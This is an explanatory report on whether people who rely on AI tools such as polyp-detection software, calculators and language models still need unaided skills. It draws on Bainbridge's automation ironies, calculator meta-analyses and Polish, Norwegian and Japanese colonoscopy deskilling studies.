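# When people who use AI still need to be able to do the work themselves

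## What is unaided competence for once a tool does the work?

Unaided competence is the ability to do a task to an acceptable standard without a machine, and in particular without artificial intelligence (AI). People lose some of it, or never gain it, when a tool takes over work that they would otherwise practise. Engineers and psychologists worried about this when industrial plants and cockpits became automatic. The worry has returned with AI systems that detect disease on medical images, draft legal documents and write software. Hardly anyone wants to keep every skill that a machine can replace, but people disagree about which skills to keep, to what standard, and at whose expense.

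A shopper whose phone has died wants to compare three small packs of coffee at £2.79 each with one large pack of the same total weight at £7.99. Without the phone's calculator, the shopper can round £2.79 up to £2.80, multiply by three and see that the large pack is cheaper. Getting it wrong would cost 38 pence. A doctor can also lose a tool partway through a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, if the software that marks suspected polyps (small growths, some of which turn into cancer) stops working. The doctor can carry on by eye. But if the doctor has come to depend on the marks, they may miss a polyp without anyone in the room noticing, and the patient may learn of it years later.

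Skill loss alone does not explain why only the doctor's case is worrying. An essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies describes the scientist David Krakauer's distinction between two kinds of mental aid. An abacus is "complementary" because practised users can picture one and keep much of their ability without a real one. A calculator is "competitive" because, without it, its users are no better at arithmetic than before, and possibly worse. Yet relying on calculators has done little harm. Whether skill loss is worrying therefore also depends on what people still need the skill for.

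### Ways to lose a skill, or never have it

Most of the current vocabulary comes from medicine. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) names four risks of handing complex work such as clinical reasoning to AI: deskilling, never-skilling, mis-skilling and automation bias.

Deskilling is the loss, through disuse, of a skill that a person once had. Berzin and Topol (2025), in *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance*, fear that it has already begun among colonoscopists. The word also has an older meaning, which causes confusion. Crowston and Bolici, in *Deskilling and upskilling with generative AI systems*, use it to mean that the work left for people requires less skill than the original job did. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, connect the term to Harry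 Braverman's 1974 account of work broken into standard pieces that need little expertise. Either kind of deskilling can happen without the other. The doctor's predicament is losing skill while the job, on paper, demands as much as ever. In this report, deskilling always means the person's loss of skill.

Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the work from the start. Natali and colleagues call it "upskilling inhibition". Trainee doctors learn by working through harder and harder cases under supervision, and a system that always supplies the answer removes the struggle those cases are meant to provide. In *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) point out that never-skilling is difficult to spot because a person who never had the skill shows no decline. It is not always harmful. They给 an example from other researchers, in which surgeons who trained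 after keyhole surgery became widespread never learned to operate without it and do not need to. The example is imperfect because surgeons sometimes have to abandon a keyhole operation and open the patient up, so someone on the team needs to know how to do that.

Mis-skilling means learning the AI's errors as fact. A student who absorbs a plausible but wrong rule from an AI explanation feels, and may appear, better informed. Tsim and colleagues suspect that mis-skilling is dangerous because it passes for learning. It is also hard to undo, since the student has to suppress the wrong rule before learning the right one.

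Automation bias, by contrast, occurs at a particular moment, when someone accepts a machine's output, or takes the lack of an alert as an all-clear, without adequate checking. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, separates errors of omission, where a clinician misses a problem because no alert appeared, from errors of commission, where wrong advice displaces a correct judgement. Highly skilled people can make both. Automation bias and deskilling probably make each other worse. Some of the articles that Natali and colleagues reviewed treat over-reliance as the cause of skill loss, and others treat it as the result.

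### Three jobs for a retained skill

A skill that a tool has taken over can still be useful in three ways. It can let a person do the work when the tool is absent or cannot handle the case, which is called fallback. It can also help them catch the tool's errors while it is running, and answer for the result by giving reasons for it and taking responsibility. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (Sparrow and Hatherley, 2019) lists the deskilling of doctors, the fragility of systems with a single point of failure, and responsibility for AI-assisted decisions as separate concerns. It is right to separate them, because a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. A second server, for example, makes outages rarer but does not help hospital staff notice the software's mistakes.

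A person who has to take over when the tool fails must be able to do every part of the task, at roughly working speed and often without warning. The acceptable standard may be lower than usual, since getting through an afternoon safely is less demanding than matching the tool's performance for a year.

Catching a tool's errors may take much less work than doing the task oneself, or it may take more. The AI researcher Jason Wei gives examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking every factual statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay.

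Mathematics shows where the difference comes from. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, distinguishes bounded checks, which confirm an answer without rebuilding it, from unbounded ones. Suppose an AI system offers an eigenvector of a matrix *A*, a non-zero vector *v* that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, so that *Av* = *λv* for some number *λ*. Finding *v* takes some algebra, but checking it takes one multiplication. If *A* has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) and the proposed *v* is (1, 1), then *Av* is (3, 3), which is 3*v*, so the answer is right. A student who could not have found the vector can still confirm it. Now suppose the system proposes that a population grows exponentially, when growth that levels off might describe it better. The student can't check that choice by substituting it into an equation. Judging it takes nearly as much competence as building the model, and Osano argues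 that it often takes more, because a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid.

*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), a paper on delegating research to AI, extends the point to experiments, arguing that auditing an experiment's code for subtle bugs requires the same expertise as writing it. Its further claim that the tasks most worth delegating are also the hardest to verify is too sweeping, because preparation can make checking easy. Wei observes that a programmer can write a thorough set of tests against which anyone can run new code. One person still needs the expertise to write the tests, but the many people who use them do not.

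When detection software marks a spot on an image of the bowel, the doctor can look at that spot. When it marks nothing, the doctor can fully check the result only by searching the whole bowel as if the software were not there, so catching an error means doing the task by hand. An unmarked image from a sensitive detector does make disease less likely, so Greengrass's warning against treating the absence of an alert as evidence that a diagnosis is absent is too strong if taken literally. But the doctor still cannot tell from the lack of an alert whether the software has missed something in this particular image.

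A person who answers for a result needs to understand the reasons behind the work. Tsim and colleagues describe a second-year resident, a doctor in specialist training, who struggled to explain the reasoning in an AI-generated note that was flawless in structure and detail. Conversely, a retired surgeon may be able to say exactly why an operation was the right one but no longer be fit to perform it. Someone who answers for AI-assisted work also needs enough confidence in their understanding to override the system, which means replacing its output with their own judgement, rightly or wrongly. A court can hold people liable who lack this understanding, but they are then blamed for errors they had no means to prevent.

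### Bainbridge's argument

The classic argument for worrying about this is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. She wrote mainly about the operators of industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck.

The argument starts with a designer who regards human operators as unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The operators keep the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. These tasks are watching the system and, when it goes wrong, taking over or calling somebody more experienced.

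Taking over from an automated system depends on skills that watching it does not exercise. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the output swing back and forth around the target. The sense of how much to adjust, and when, fades with disuse, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching may now be an inexperienced one. Bainbridge adds that when the readings look strange, an operator out of practice cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was a mistake.

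Knowledge fades as well. People easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, which a classroom cannot replace. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the plant's current state and where it is heading, which takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over to form this picture, but an operator who has just been called in by an alarm does not have that time.

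Operators take over when something is wrong, which is when the process is likely to need unusual actions. These difficult cases take more skill than an average day's work, but automation now handles the routine cases that would have kept operators in practice.

Having the operator only monitor the computer does not help. People cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display on which very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. A more basic problem is that the plant installed the computer because it makes these decisions better than the operator does, and faster than the operator can follow. The operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task" because it is unclear why the operator's judgement should count for more than the computer's.

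The first generation of an automated system can look safer than it is, because its monitors used to do the work by hand and are, in Bainbridge's phrase, "riding on their skills". Their successors will not have those skills. The most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training, because daily work no longer provides any.

Bainbridge limited this argument to certain cases. If stopping the process is simple and cheap, the machine can stop itself and nobody has to take over. If a failure unfolds within a few seconds, only an automatic response is fast enough. The argument is strongest when the work cannot simply stop and a person has just enough time to make a difference. The colonoscopy is easier to stop than an aircraft in flight, since the doctor can usually pause or rebook. But that helps only if the doctor knows the software has failed.

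Only part of Bainbridge's argument carries over to AI. The part about knowledge does, because a lawyer who no longer reads cases loses practice and feedback just as the plant operator did. Keeping a running picture of the process matters less to someone with an afternoon to review a draft contract, and Bainbridge grants that people working without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. The division between routine cases for the machine and hard cases for people applies least well. Wei expects a "jagged edge" of machine intelligence, with AI much stronger wherever answers are easy to verify. If so, people will be left with the cases in which the AI fails, some of which may be easy for a human. Preparing for those cases may still be difficult, because plant operators could be drilled on a list of known faults, while the user of an AI system may not know where it will fail.

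### Five conditions

Whether any of the three jobs needs doing depends on the tool and on the setting. Five conditions make unaided skill worth keeping:

- The AI may be absent, because of an outage or because the work has moved somewhere without it, and then the task depends on fallback.
- Its errors may be hidden, so that a wrong output looks like a right one to the person who receives it, and then the skill has to catch them.
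- Its abilities may be uneven, with high accuracy on some cases and low accuracy on others that look similar to the user, which calls for error-catching to recognise the weak cases and fallback to deal with them.
- The stakes may be serious, which raises the value of all three jobs.
- A person may be answerable in law for the result, and then needs to be able to explain it, to challenge it and if necessary to override it.

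Unlike the other conditions, seriousness creates no work for a skill by itself, but it multiplies the importance of the work they create. The shopper fully meets the condition of absence, but that hardly matters with 38 pence at stake, whereas the doctor may meet all five conditions at once.

Even then, the case for keeping the skill depends on whether people working unaided are good enough to do the job that the conditions create, and on how much practice, testing and lost output it takes to keep them that good. If a doctor's own search would find nothing that the software misses, more practice at searching will not help the doctor catch the software's errors, however serious they are. The same practice could still be worthwhile as preparation for times when the software is unavailable.

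## Why has relying on calculators done so little harm?

People who expect AI to do little damage to human skills often point to the calculator. Teachers and parents feared that pupils who used one would never learn arithmetic, but for the most part they learned it anyway. The main evidence comes from two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart's 1986 meta-analysis covered 79 studies, and A. J. Ellington's 2003 one covered 54 more.

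### What pupils could do without the calculator

The studies compared pupils who used calculators in maths lessons with pupils who did not. Some of the final tests allowed calculators, but only the tests without them measure what pupils could do unaided. *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2018), a review for an English education charity, gives the results for each kind of test.

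They express the results as effect sizes, the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. A positive number here favours the pupils who had calculators in lessons. On calculation tests that allowed a calculator, Hembree and Dessart found an effect of 0.636 and Ellington found 0.32. On tests without one, the effects were 0.137 and −0.02. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.636 puts the average calculator-taught pupil level with about the 74th percentile of the other group, while 0.137 puts that pupil at about the 55th. Most of the advantage was therefore gone on tests without a calculator, but pupils who had learned with calculators were no worse at working unaided than those who had learned without them.

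Hembree and Dessart found one exception. In Grade 4, when American children are nine or ten, calculator use was associated with worse results on tests without a calculator, with an effect of −0.152 across seven studies. In *Model for meta-analysis of research in education* (1984), the doctoral thesis behind the 1986 article, Hembree concluded that sustained use at that age appears to damage basic skills. Seven studies are weak evidence for singling out one school year, but Hodgen and colleagues describe a similar pattern in international test data from 2007. In Year 5, the English equivalent of Grade 4, pupils did worse in countries that left calculator use unrestricted than in countries that restricted or banned it. By Year 9, pupils in the unrestricted countries did better than those in countries with a ban. The countries also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't establish whether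 calculator rules caused these differences.

The most likely explanation is that calculators do the most harm while children are still learning the sums that the calculator does for them, which would be a case of never-skilling. *Calculators as a case study for GenAI adoption in education* (2025) draws that lesson from a recent review by McNeil and colleagues of how children become fluent in arithmetic. Using a calculator improves children's performance at the time, but they retain less, so they should become fluent before they start using one.

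Older pupils may have escaped harm because they kept practising. Hembree's favourable result was for calculators used alongside traditional teaching. An English project called Calculator-Aware Number went further, teaching primary pupils to break numbers apart in their heads and expecting them to decide when to use a calculator. In a follow-up that Hodgen and colleagues cite, these pupils understood arithmetic better than a comparison group, were more fluent in it and used calculators less. An employer who buys a tool to save time is unlikely to train staff to work without it.

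The classroom studies also don't measure deskilling in adults who have barely done long division since leaving school. Most tested pupils immediately after the teaching, and too few tested them again later for Ellington to draw conclusions about retention. In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, Guest (2025) argues on conceptual grounds, without an experiment, that adults who use calculators lose none of the mathematics they already have. Osano, however, accepts that mental arithmetic did suffer. Many adults have probably become slower and less accurate at sums on paper. If so, calculators have done little harm despite some loss of skill.

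### Do people notice when a calculator is wrong?

One common explanation is that a calculator's mistakes are easy to see. LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, tested this with an on-screen calculator programmed to give some wrong answers. They told university students that they needed help testing a tutoring program. In the first of three studies, 120 students received the rigged version, which gave correct answers to four of six problems and added 15% to the answers to the other two.

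In one of those two problems, students had to work out how old a grandmother born in 1942 was in 1994 or, in an abstract version, subtract 1,942 from 1,994. The calculator showed 60 instead of 52. The other problem required dividing 6,766 by 12, and the calculator showed 648 instead of about 564. LaCour and colleagues counted students as suspicious if they re-entered the calculation or replaced the displayed answer with the right one. Among those who used the calculator, 20 of 94 (21%) were suspicious on the subtraction and 8 of 109 (7%) on the division. In a comment box at the end, 4 of the 120 students mentioned any suspicion.

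An error of 15% is perhaps easy to miss, so in the second study the researchers raised it to 120%, which made the grandmother 114. Of the calculator users, 61% showed suspicion about her age, but only 15% did about the division, even though the displayed answer was more than double the true one. The researchers also added errors that break a rule of arithmetic. When the calculator gave a negative answer to −9 × −7, 58% of users reacted. When it gave 3.45 for 0.5 × 0.9, only 26% did, although half of 0.9 cannot be more than 0.9.

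Lack of effort does not seem to explain this. In the third study, LaCour and colleagues offered the best performers a chance to win gift cards. The students scored higher in general maths but were no more suspicious of the calculator than before.

Students who scored higher on numeracy, a measure of how well people understand and use numbers, were more likely to react to the errors in all three studies. Concrete wording also helped once the errors were large. When the researchers compared the studies, making the errors larger raised suspicion only among students who saw the concrete versions. For example, 114 looks unremarkable as the answer to a subtraction but odd as a grandmother's age.

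The students were working for course credit, and the calculator had just given them two correct answers. Most had probably never used a calculator that miscalculated, so trusting it was reasonable. But hidden errors usually come from a tool that has given people no reason to doubt it. The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that calculators are safe because users catch their mistakes.

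### Few errors and a narrow job

Calculators are safe mainly because they make so few mistakes. The number of wrong answers that get past a user is the number the tool produces multiplied by the share the user misses. Suppose that users miss four in five, roughly the rate for the grandmother's age in the first study. A calculator that made one mistake in a million calculations would leave 0.8 unnoticed errors per million calculations. A tool that made one in twenty would leave 40,000. To match the calculator, that tool's users could miss no more than 16 in every million of its errors. The error rates are invented, but the comparison shows that a user's carelessness matters little only when the tool is nearly perfect.

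Real calculators do occasionally fail, but rarely enough that one such fault made the news. Nick (2000), in *Florida [Casio] Calculators Give Wrong Answers*, a post on a calculator enthusiasts' site, passed on a newspaper report about calculators that Florida had issued for school tests. Pupils who typed too fast could get 81 instead of 27 for 3 × 3 × 3.

Far more often, the calculator works correctly but the user has entered the wrong calculation. LaCour and colleagues included one problem, simplifying −5.25², on which they had not rigged the calculator. By convention the square comes before the minus sign, so the answer is −27.5625. Only 7 of 120 students in the second study got it right. Most of the others squared the number correctly but gave a positive answer. Some calculators also differ in the order in which they carry out operations, so two can show different answers without either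 miscalculating. For 1 ÷ 2√2, one model may divide 1 by the whole of 2√2 and show 0.354, while another divides 1 by 2 first and shows 0.707.

Mistakes of this kind can be dangerous. Suppose a nurse has to give 5 milligrams of a drug from a vial that holds 50 milligrams in each millilitre. The right volume is 5 ÷ 50, or 0.1 millilitres. If the nurse enters the numbers the wrong way round, the calculator shows 10, a hundredfold overdose. *Medication dosage calculation among nursing students* (2022), a literature review, covers three studies of whether calculators help with such problems. In one, students with calculators made fewer arithmetic errors but more conceptual ones. Another found a slight improvement that may have been due to chance, and no improvement on the conceptual problems. The third found no significant difference. Together, the studies suggest that calculators help little with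 the conceptual part of the task, where mistakes matter most.

To protect patients, nurses need to know which number to divide by which and roughly how large the answer should be, but they don't need to practise long division. If one millilitre of a drug holds ten times the prescribed dose, any answer above one millilitre must be wrong. That check takes a few seconds and no written arithmetic. Entering the calculation a second time is also quick, and it catches most typing errors because people seldom make the same one twice. It would not have helped the students in LaCour and colleagues' study, whose rigged calculator gave the same wrong answer every time, and it would not help a nurse who had misunderstood the problem.

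These checks deserve less credit than they often get for how little harm calculators have done. LaCour and colleagues cite earlier research in which students almost never estimated an answer before calculating it. Estimation protects people who make a habit of it, which is why Hodgen and colleagues support teaching it along with the calculator. Everyone else is protected mostly because calculators are reliable and mistakes in everyday sums do little harm.

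Because a calculator's job is so narrow, every use also exercises the skill of setting up the problem, which is the skill most likely to prevent a serious error. As Guest points out, someone who uses a calculator to add still has to know which numbers to enter, which operation to choose and how to work the machine. They cannot give it the grandmother's birthday and ask it to work out what to do. People do stop practising the steps of the calculation, but the machine carries those out almost perfectly.

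### Does the precedent carry over to AI?

Osano accepts that calculators did not ruin mathematical competence but argues that this offers no reassurance about generative AI, which produces text, code or images. Osano says calculators were safe because students learned the basics first and because the tool handled only a limited part of the work. Teachers can still insist on the basics, but Osano argues that generative AI differs from a calculator in its scope and in how easily a user can tell where it is reliable.

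A calculator cannot build a model of a population, prove a theorem or explain a result, so students still had to learn to do these things, whether or not anyone had planned for it. Generative AI can produce plausible work on all three, so students can now use it to avoid learning any of them.

On legibility, Osano describes the calculator as "reliable within its domain and silent outside it", whereas generative AI can be wrong in fluent, confident prose, and a novice has no way to spot the error. A correct step-by-step explanation helps a student learn, but an incorrect one makes the error more convincing. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which language models that were asked how sure they were mostly gave figures between 80% and 100%, whether or not they were right.

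A calculator gives a result even when the user enters the wrong calculation, as the students who squared −5.25 found out, so wrong answers are harder to spot than Osano suggests. The calculator's advantage is that users know where to look for a mistake. The arithmetic is almost certainly right, so if the result looks odd, the fault is probably in what they typed. With a language model, the fault may be in the arithmetic, the facts, the choice of method or the explanation, and the user has to consider all of them.

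The argument about legibility may also weaken with time. Some of the evidence Osano cites for AI's errors in mathematics dates from 2023. By 2025, according to Margondai and colleagues, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, on problems written for that year's competition. If models become reliable enough at university exercises, students will have less need to catch the models' errors in them. But the argument about scope grows stronger as models improve, because students have to do less alone and so practise fewer parts of the subject by default.

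People can safely delegate work they cannot check if somebody has established that the tool does it reliably. Hardly anyone who presses a calculator's sine key could check the result by hand to eight decimal places, but other people have tested the calculator thoroughly, and its job is narrow enough to test. Osano proposes that students should delegate only as much as they can independently verify, which is sensible for a tool with an unknown error rate but too strict as a general rule. Establishing that a language model is reliable is much harder, because people ask it for so many different things.

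Margondai and colleagues give a similar reason why generative AI might not follow the pattern. Earlier tools took over storage and calculation but left people to compose their own thoughts, and generative systems can take over the composing as well. They call this a hypothesis with early and limited support, and treat the calculator studies as substantial evidence against it. Osano likewise grants that the differences do not prove that skills will waste away. They show only that the history of calculator use cannot settle the question, as Osano rightly concludes.

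van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, are more optimistic. Their letter to a medical journal responds to a study in which doctors found fewer polyps without AI after a period of working with it. They argue that some of what looks like deskilling is "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere. A doctor who no longer has to scan every frame for polyps might take more care to expose the whole bowel wall, judge which growths matter and decide what to do next. In their view this becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities that people need when the automation is absent, degraded or misleading. With proper management, they write, it can build trust in AI "much as with calculators and autopilot".

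Reallocation is possible, and it is a fair description of what happened to arithmetic. Whether it happens in colonoscopy depends on what doctors do with the attention they save. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, in a letter printed beside that of van de Sande and colleagues, cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less far across the bowel wall when the software was running, and the doctors mistook normal tissue for polyps more often. That looks more like waiting for the software to mark something than searching more widely, although one experiment on eye movements does not show that patients came to harm.

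The comparison also groups calculators with autopilots, although calculators were safe without much effort and autopilots need training and procedures to keep them safe. Accountants don't have to practice without a calculator or take yearly tests in long division. Pilots still train to fly without the autopilot, because it can disconnect and they would have to land the plane themselves. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend similar precautions for doctors, such as AI-off practice and separate audits of their performance with and without AI, which implies that AI in the clinic is not much like a calculator.

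### Four tools compared

Satellite navigation falls between the calculator and the newer systems. Its users seem to lose some skill, since Margondai and colleagues cite research in which habitual users had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years. Most people accept that risk, because a wrong turn in town usually delays them only a few minutes and they can often see the mistake from the road. Failures can be far more serious for a ship's crew or a pilot.

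Lesion-detection software, such as the kind that marks polyps, performs more unevenly than either. Levartovsky and Kopylov note that it has helped doctors find adenomas, a common type of polyp that can become cancerous, but has not helped as much with serrated polyps, which look different and can also become cancerous. A doctor who has seen the software find many adenomas has little reason to suspect that it is worse at finding serrated polyps.

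The table compares the four tools on the five conditions. It describes typical use, and how well a tool meets a condition can vary widely with the setting.

| Condition | Calculator | Satellite navigation | Lesion detection | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool may be absent | Rarely, and almost any phone can replace it | Sometimes, when the signal or battery fails | Sometimes, during a fault or in a clinic that lacks it | Sometimes, during an outage or where rules forbid it |
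| Errors may be hidden | Users miss many, but the device makes very few | Partly: a blocked road is obvious, a slow route is not | Yes, when it misses a lesion; a false mark is easier to inspect | Yes, a wrong answer can read as well as a right one |
| Ability may be uneven | Hardly at all within arithmetic | Somewhat, where maps are out of date | Yes, with less benefit for serrated polyps than for adenomas | Yes, across a very wide range of tasks |
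| Stakes may be serious | Usually not, but a drug dose can be | Usually not on a familiar road, but they can be at sea | Yes, a missed lesion can become cancer | Anything from a party invitation to a diagnosis |
| A person may be answerable in law | Yes, when the result goes into a tax return or a dose | Yes, the driver remains responsible for driving safely | Yes, the doctor may have to justify the examination | Often, when a professional acts on the output or signs it |

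## Does using AI weaken people's own skill?

The most direct evidence on whether AI weakens an existing skill comes from colonoscopy. Doctors were finding polyps by eye long before detection software arrived, hospitals kept count of what they found, and some clinics now use the software for only some examinations. Researchers can therefore compare the same doctors' unaided work before and after they began using it. Evidence on whether AI keeps learners from developing a skill in the first place, called never-skilling, comes mostly from short experiments in classrooms and online. These learners have no earlier skill to lose, so researchers have to compare people who learned with the tool to people who learned without it.

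### The adenoma detection rate

A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the percentage of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Nobody can tell from a single examination whether the doctor missed one, but a doctor whose rate over several hundred patients is much lower than that of colleagues who see similar patients is probably missing some. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer after the examination. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) gives the current target for doctors in the United States as 35%.

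The adenoma detection rate is a crude measure. A patient with five adenomas counts the same as a patient with one, however dangerous the adenomas are. The rate also depends on who the patients are, because adenomas are more common in men and in older people. A doctor's rate may fall because the doctor has become worse at searching or because more of that month's patients were young women.

### A fall in Poland

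Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) reported the fall in unaided detection that van de Sande and colleagues interpreted as skill reallocation. They studied four Polish endoscopy centres that introduced detection software in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used the software. They compared unaided examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with unaided examinations from the three months after.

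The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the change and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. At their old rate they would have found adenomas in about 184 of those 648 patients, 39 more than they did. The 95% confidence interval for the fall, a range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

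Researchers often express such changes as an odds ratio. The odds of finding an adenoma are the probability of finding one divided by the probability of not finding one, so a rate of 28.4% gives odds of 0.40 and a rate of 22.4% gives odds of 0.29. The odds ratio is 0.29 divided by 0.40, or about 0.73. After adjusting for differences such as the patients' age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues found a ratio of 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89.

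Most of the objections concern other things that changed at the same time. Patients were not randomised between the earlier and later periods, and according to Zhou, the share of women fell from 62% to 55% and more patients had sedation. The change in the sex ratio can't explain the fall in detection. Men were more likely than women to have an adenoma, so a group with more men should have had a higher detection rate, and the adjusted fall is slightly larger than the raw one.

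Unrecorded differences are harder to rule out. Zhou points out that the published account does not make clear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random. If doctors tended to use the software on people they thought likely to have polyps, the unaided group would have had fewer adenomas to find.

The doctors may also have been busier, and tired or hurried doctors find less. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 before the change to 1,382 after it, counting those with and without AI. Figures on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel would help to settle whether workload played a part, but the study did not report them.

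The other outcomes are less clear. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a proportional drop about as large as that in the detection rate, but the interval just includes no change. Advanced adenomas, which carry a higher risk of cancer, stayed level at about 0.06 per colonoscopy. The doctors found cancer in eight of the later patients and six of the earlier ones. Perhaps the doctors were missing mainly small growths that mattered less. Or there may have been too few advanced adenomas to show a difference, since the interval allows for a rise or fall of about half.

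Osmani also doubts that someone with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors' habits may have changed instead. A doctor used to the software's marks may search less thoroughly without them, even though they still can search just as well. The patient is no better off, but the difference matters to the hospital because a reminder might restore a habit, though not a lost skill.

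In a reply printed beside the letter from van de Sande and colleagues, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori say that they designed the study to generate hypotheses and that the field now needs rigorous trials. They also raise the possibility that existing trials overstate the software's benefit, because doctors who used AI on other days may have become worse at finding adenomas without it. In a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials cited by Zhou, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it, and the second figure might have been higher if the doctors had never used AI. Suppose the software brought the Polish doctors to a rate of 30%. It would appear to add 7.6 points when compared with their unaided rate after they started using AI, but only 1.6 points when compared with their rate before. Zhou thinks this possibility is hard to support without checking whether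 the doctors working unaided in each trial had used AI before.

The journal has also published a corrigendum to the Polish article. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the same detection rates as Zhou did a year earlier. It classes the finding as a "signal", meaning a result from a single study or from a design that allows other explanations. Sánchez found no other direct evidence on deskilling, although Norwegian and Japanese studies of the same question had appeared by then.

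### No measurable fall in Norway

Mori also worked on the Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). It followed 13 doctors before they had detection software, while they used it, and after they stopped. Six were experienced and had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Together they performed 5,013 examinations for the study.

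Pedersen and colleagues counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. This measure excludes smaller polyps, whose detection may matter least, and doesn't require a laboratory report. But it includes some polyps that are not adenomas, and it depends on the doctor's estimate of size.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after against before (95% interval) |
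|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% of 1,075 | 26.7% of 1,088 | 27.2% of 1,045 | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% of 678 | 39.5% of 651 | 36.3% of 476 | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

Pedersen and colleagues conclude that neither group lost or gained skill. For the experienced doctors, this was a weak test of dependence, because the software had not helped them find more polyps. They suggest that some doctors may have been reluctant to use it, and report that some endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing. A doctor who pays little attention to the software keeps practising the search, so taking it away should change very little. The experienced doctors' detection rate did not drop when they stopped using the software, which is evidence against the possibility that they had searched less carefully while it made up the difference.

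Despite the words "no deskilling," the confidence intervals do not rule out some loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, an odds ratio between 0.76 and 1.12 means that a starting rate of 28.3% could have ended up between about 23% and 31%. That range excludes a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate (an odds ratio of 0.69) but includes a loss of up to five percentage points. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted different things.

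Among the less experienced doctors, the rate was higher after AI than before it, mostly because different people were doing the examinations. The three doctors with the lowest rates in the first phase performed 299 colonoscopies then and only 56 in the last phase. The other four found polyps in 37.5% of their patients before AI and 38.8% after it. The first and last phases were also 17 months apart on average, and the skill these doctors gained from ordinary experience in that time could have hidden some loss of skill caused by the software.

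Pedersen and colleagues also report that, between the first and last phases, six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same. Those counts are weak evidence, because if a doctor's true rate is 30% and they perform 100 colonoscopies in each phase, chance alone will often change the measured rate by six or seven percentage points.

The Norwegian and Polish results may differ because of when the doctors were measured. Budzyń and colleagues looked at unaided examinations by doctors who were still using AI on other days. Pedersen and colleagues looked at unaided examinations after doctors had stopped using it, and they suggest that deskilling may disappear once the software is gone. Their study could not test this, because it included no unaided examinations during the second phase, when doctors were using AI. It also averaged results across the whole last phase, so if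 doctors searched poorly for their first 20 examinations without the software and then recovered, the next 80 or more would have hidden most of the drop.

### Three years in Japan

The Japanese study is closer to the Polish setup because its doctors worked both with and without AI over the same period. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied one centre that had installed detection software in half its examination units. Over three years, they compared 2,356 patients examined with the software to 2,356 similar patients examined without it.

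Researchers tracked detection with a running total that rose or fell after each examination, depending on whether the doctor found an adenoma. A lasting change in the detection rate would change the total's slope. Detection without the AI software did not decline. Doctors who had detected adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the software was introduced improved even in the examinations without it, and those who had started below 25% showed no significant change.

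This is better evidence against a lasting decline than the Norwegian study provides, but doctors could also have improved for other reasons over three years. The study had no group that worked without AI throughout, so we can't tell how much the doctors would have improved without it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, presents the results as reassuring but notes that they come from a single centre and that developers of the software were on the research team. The editorial also misleadingly describes the fall in the Polish study as greatest among less experienced doctors, when all 19 doctors in that study were highly experienced.

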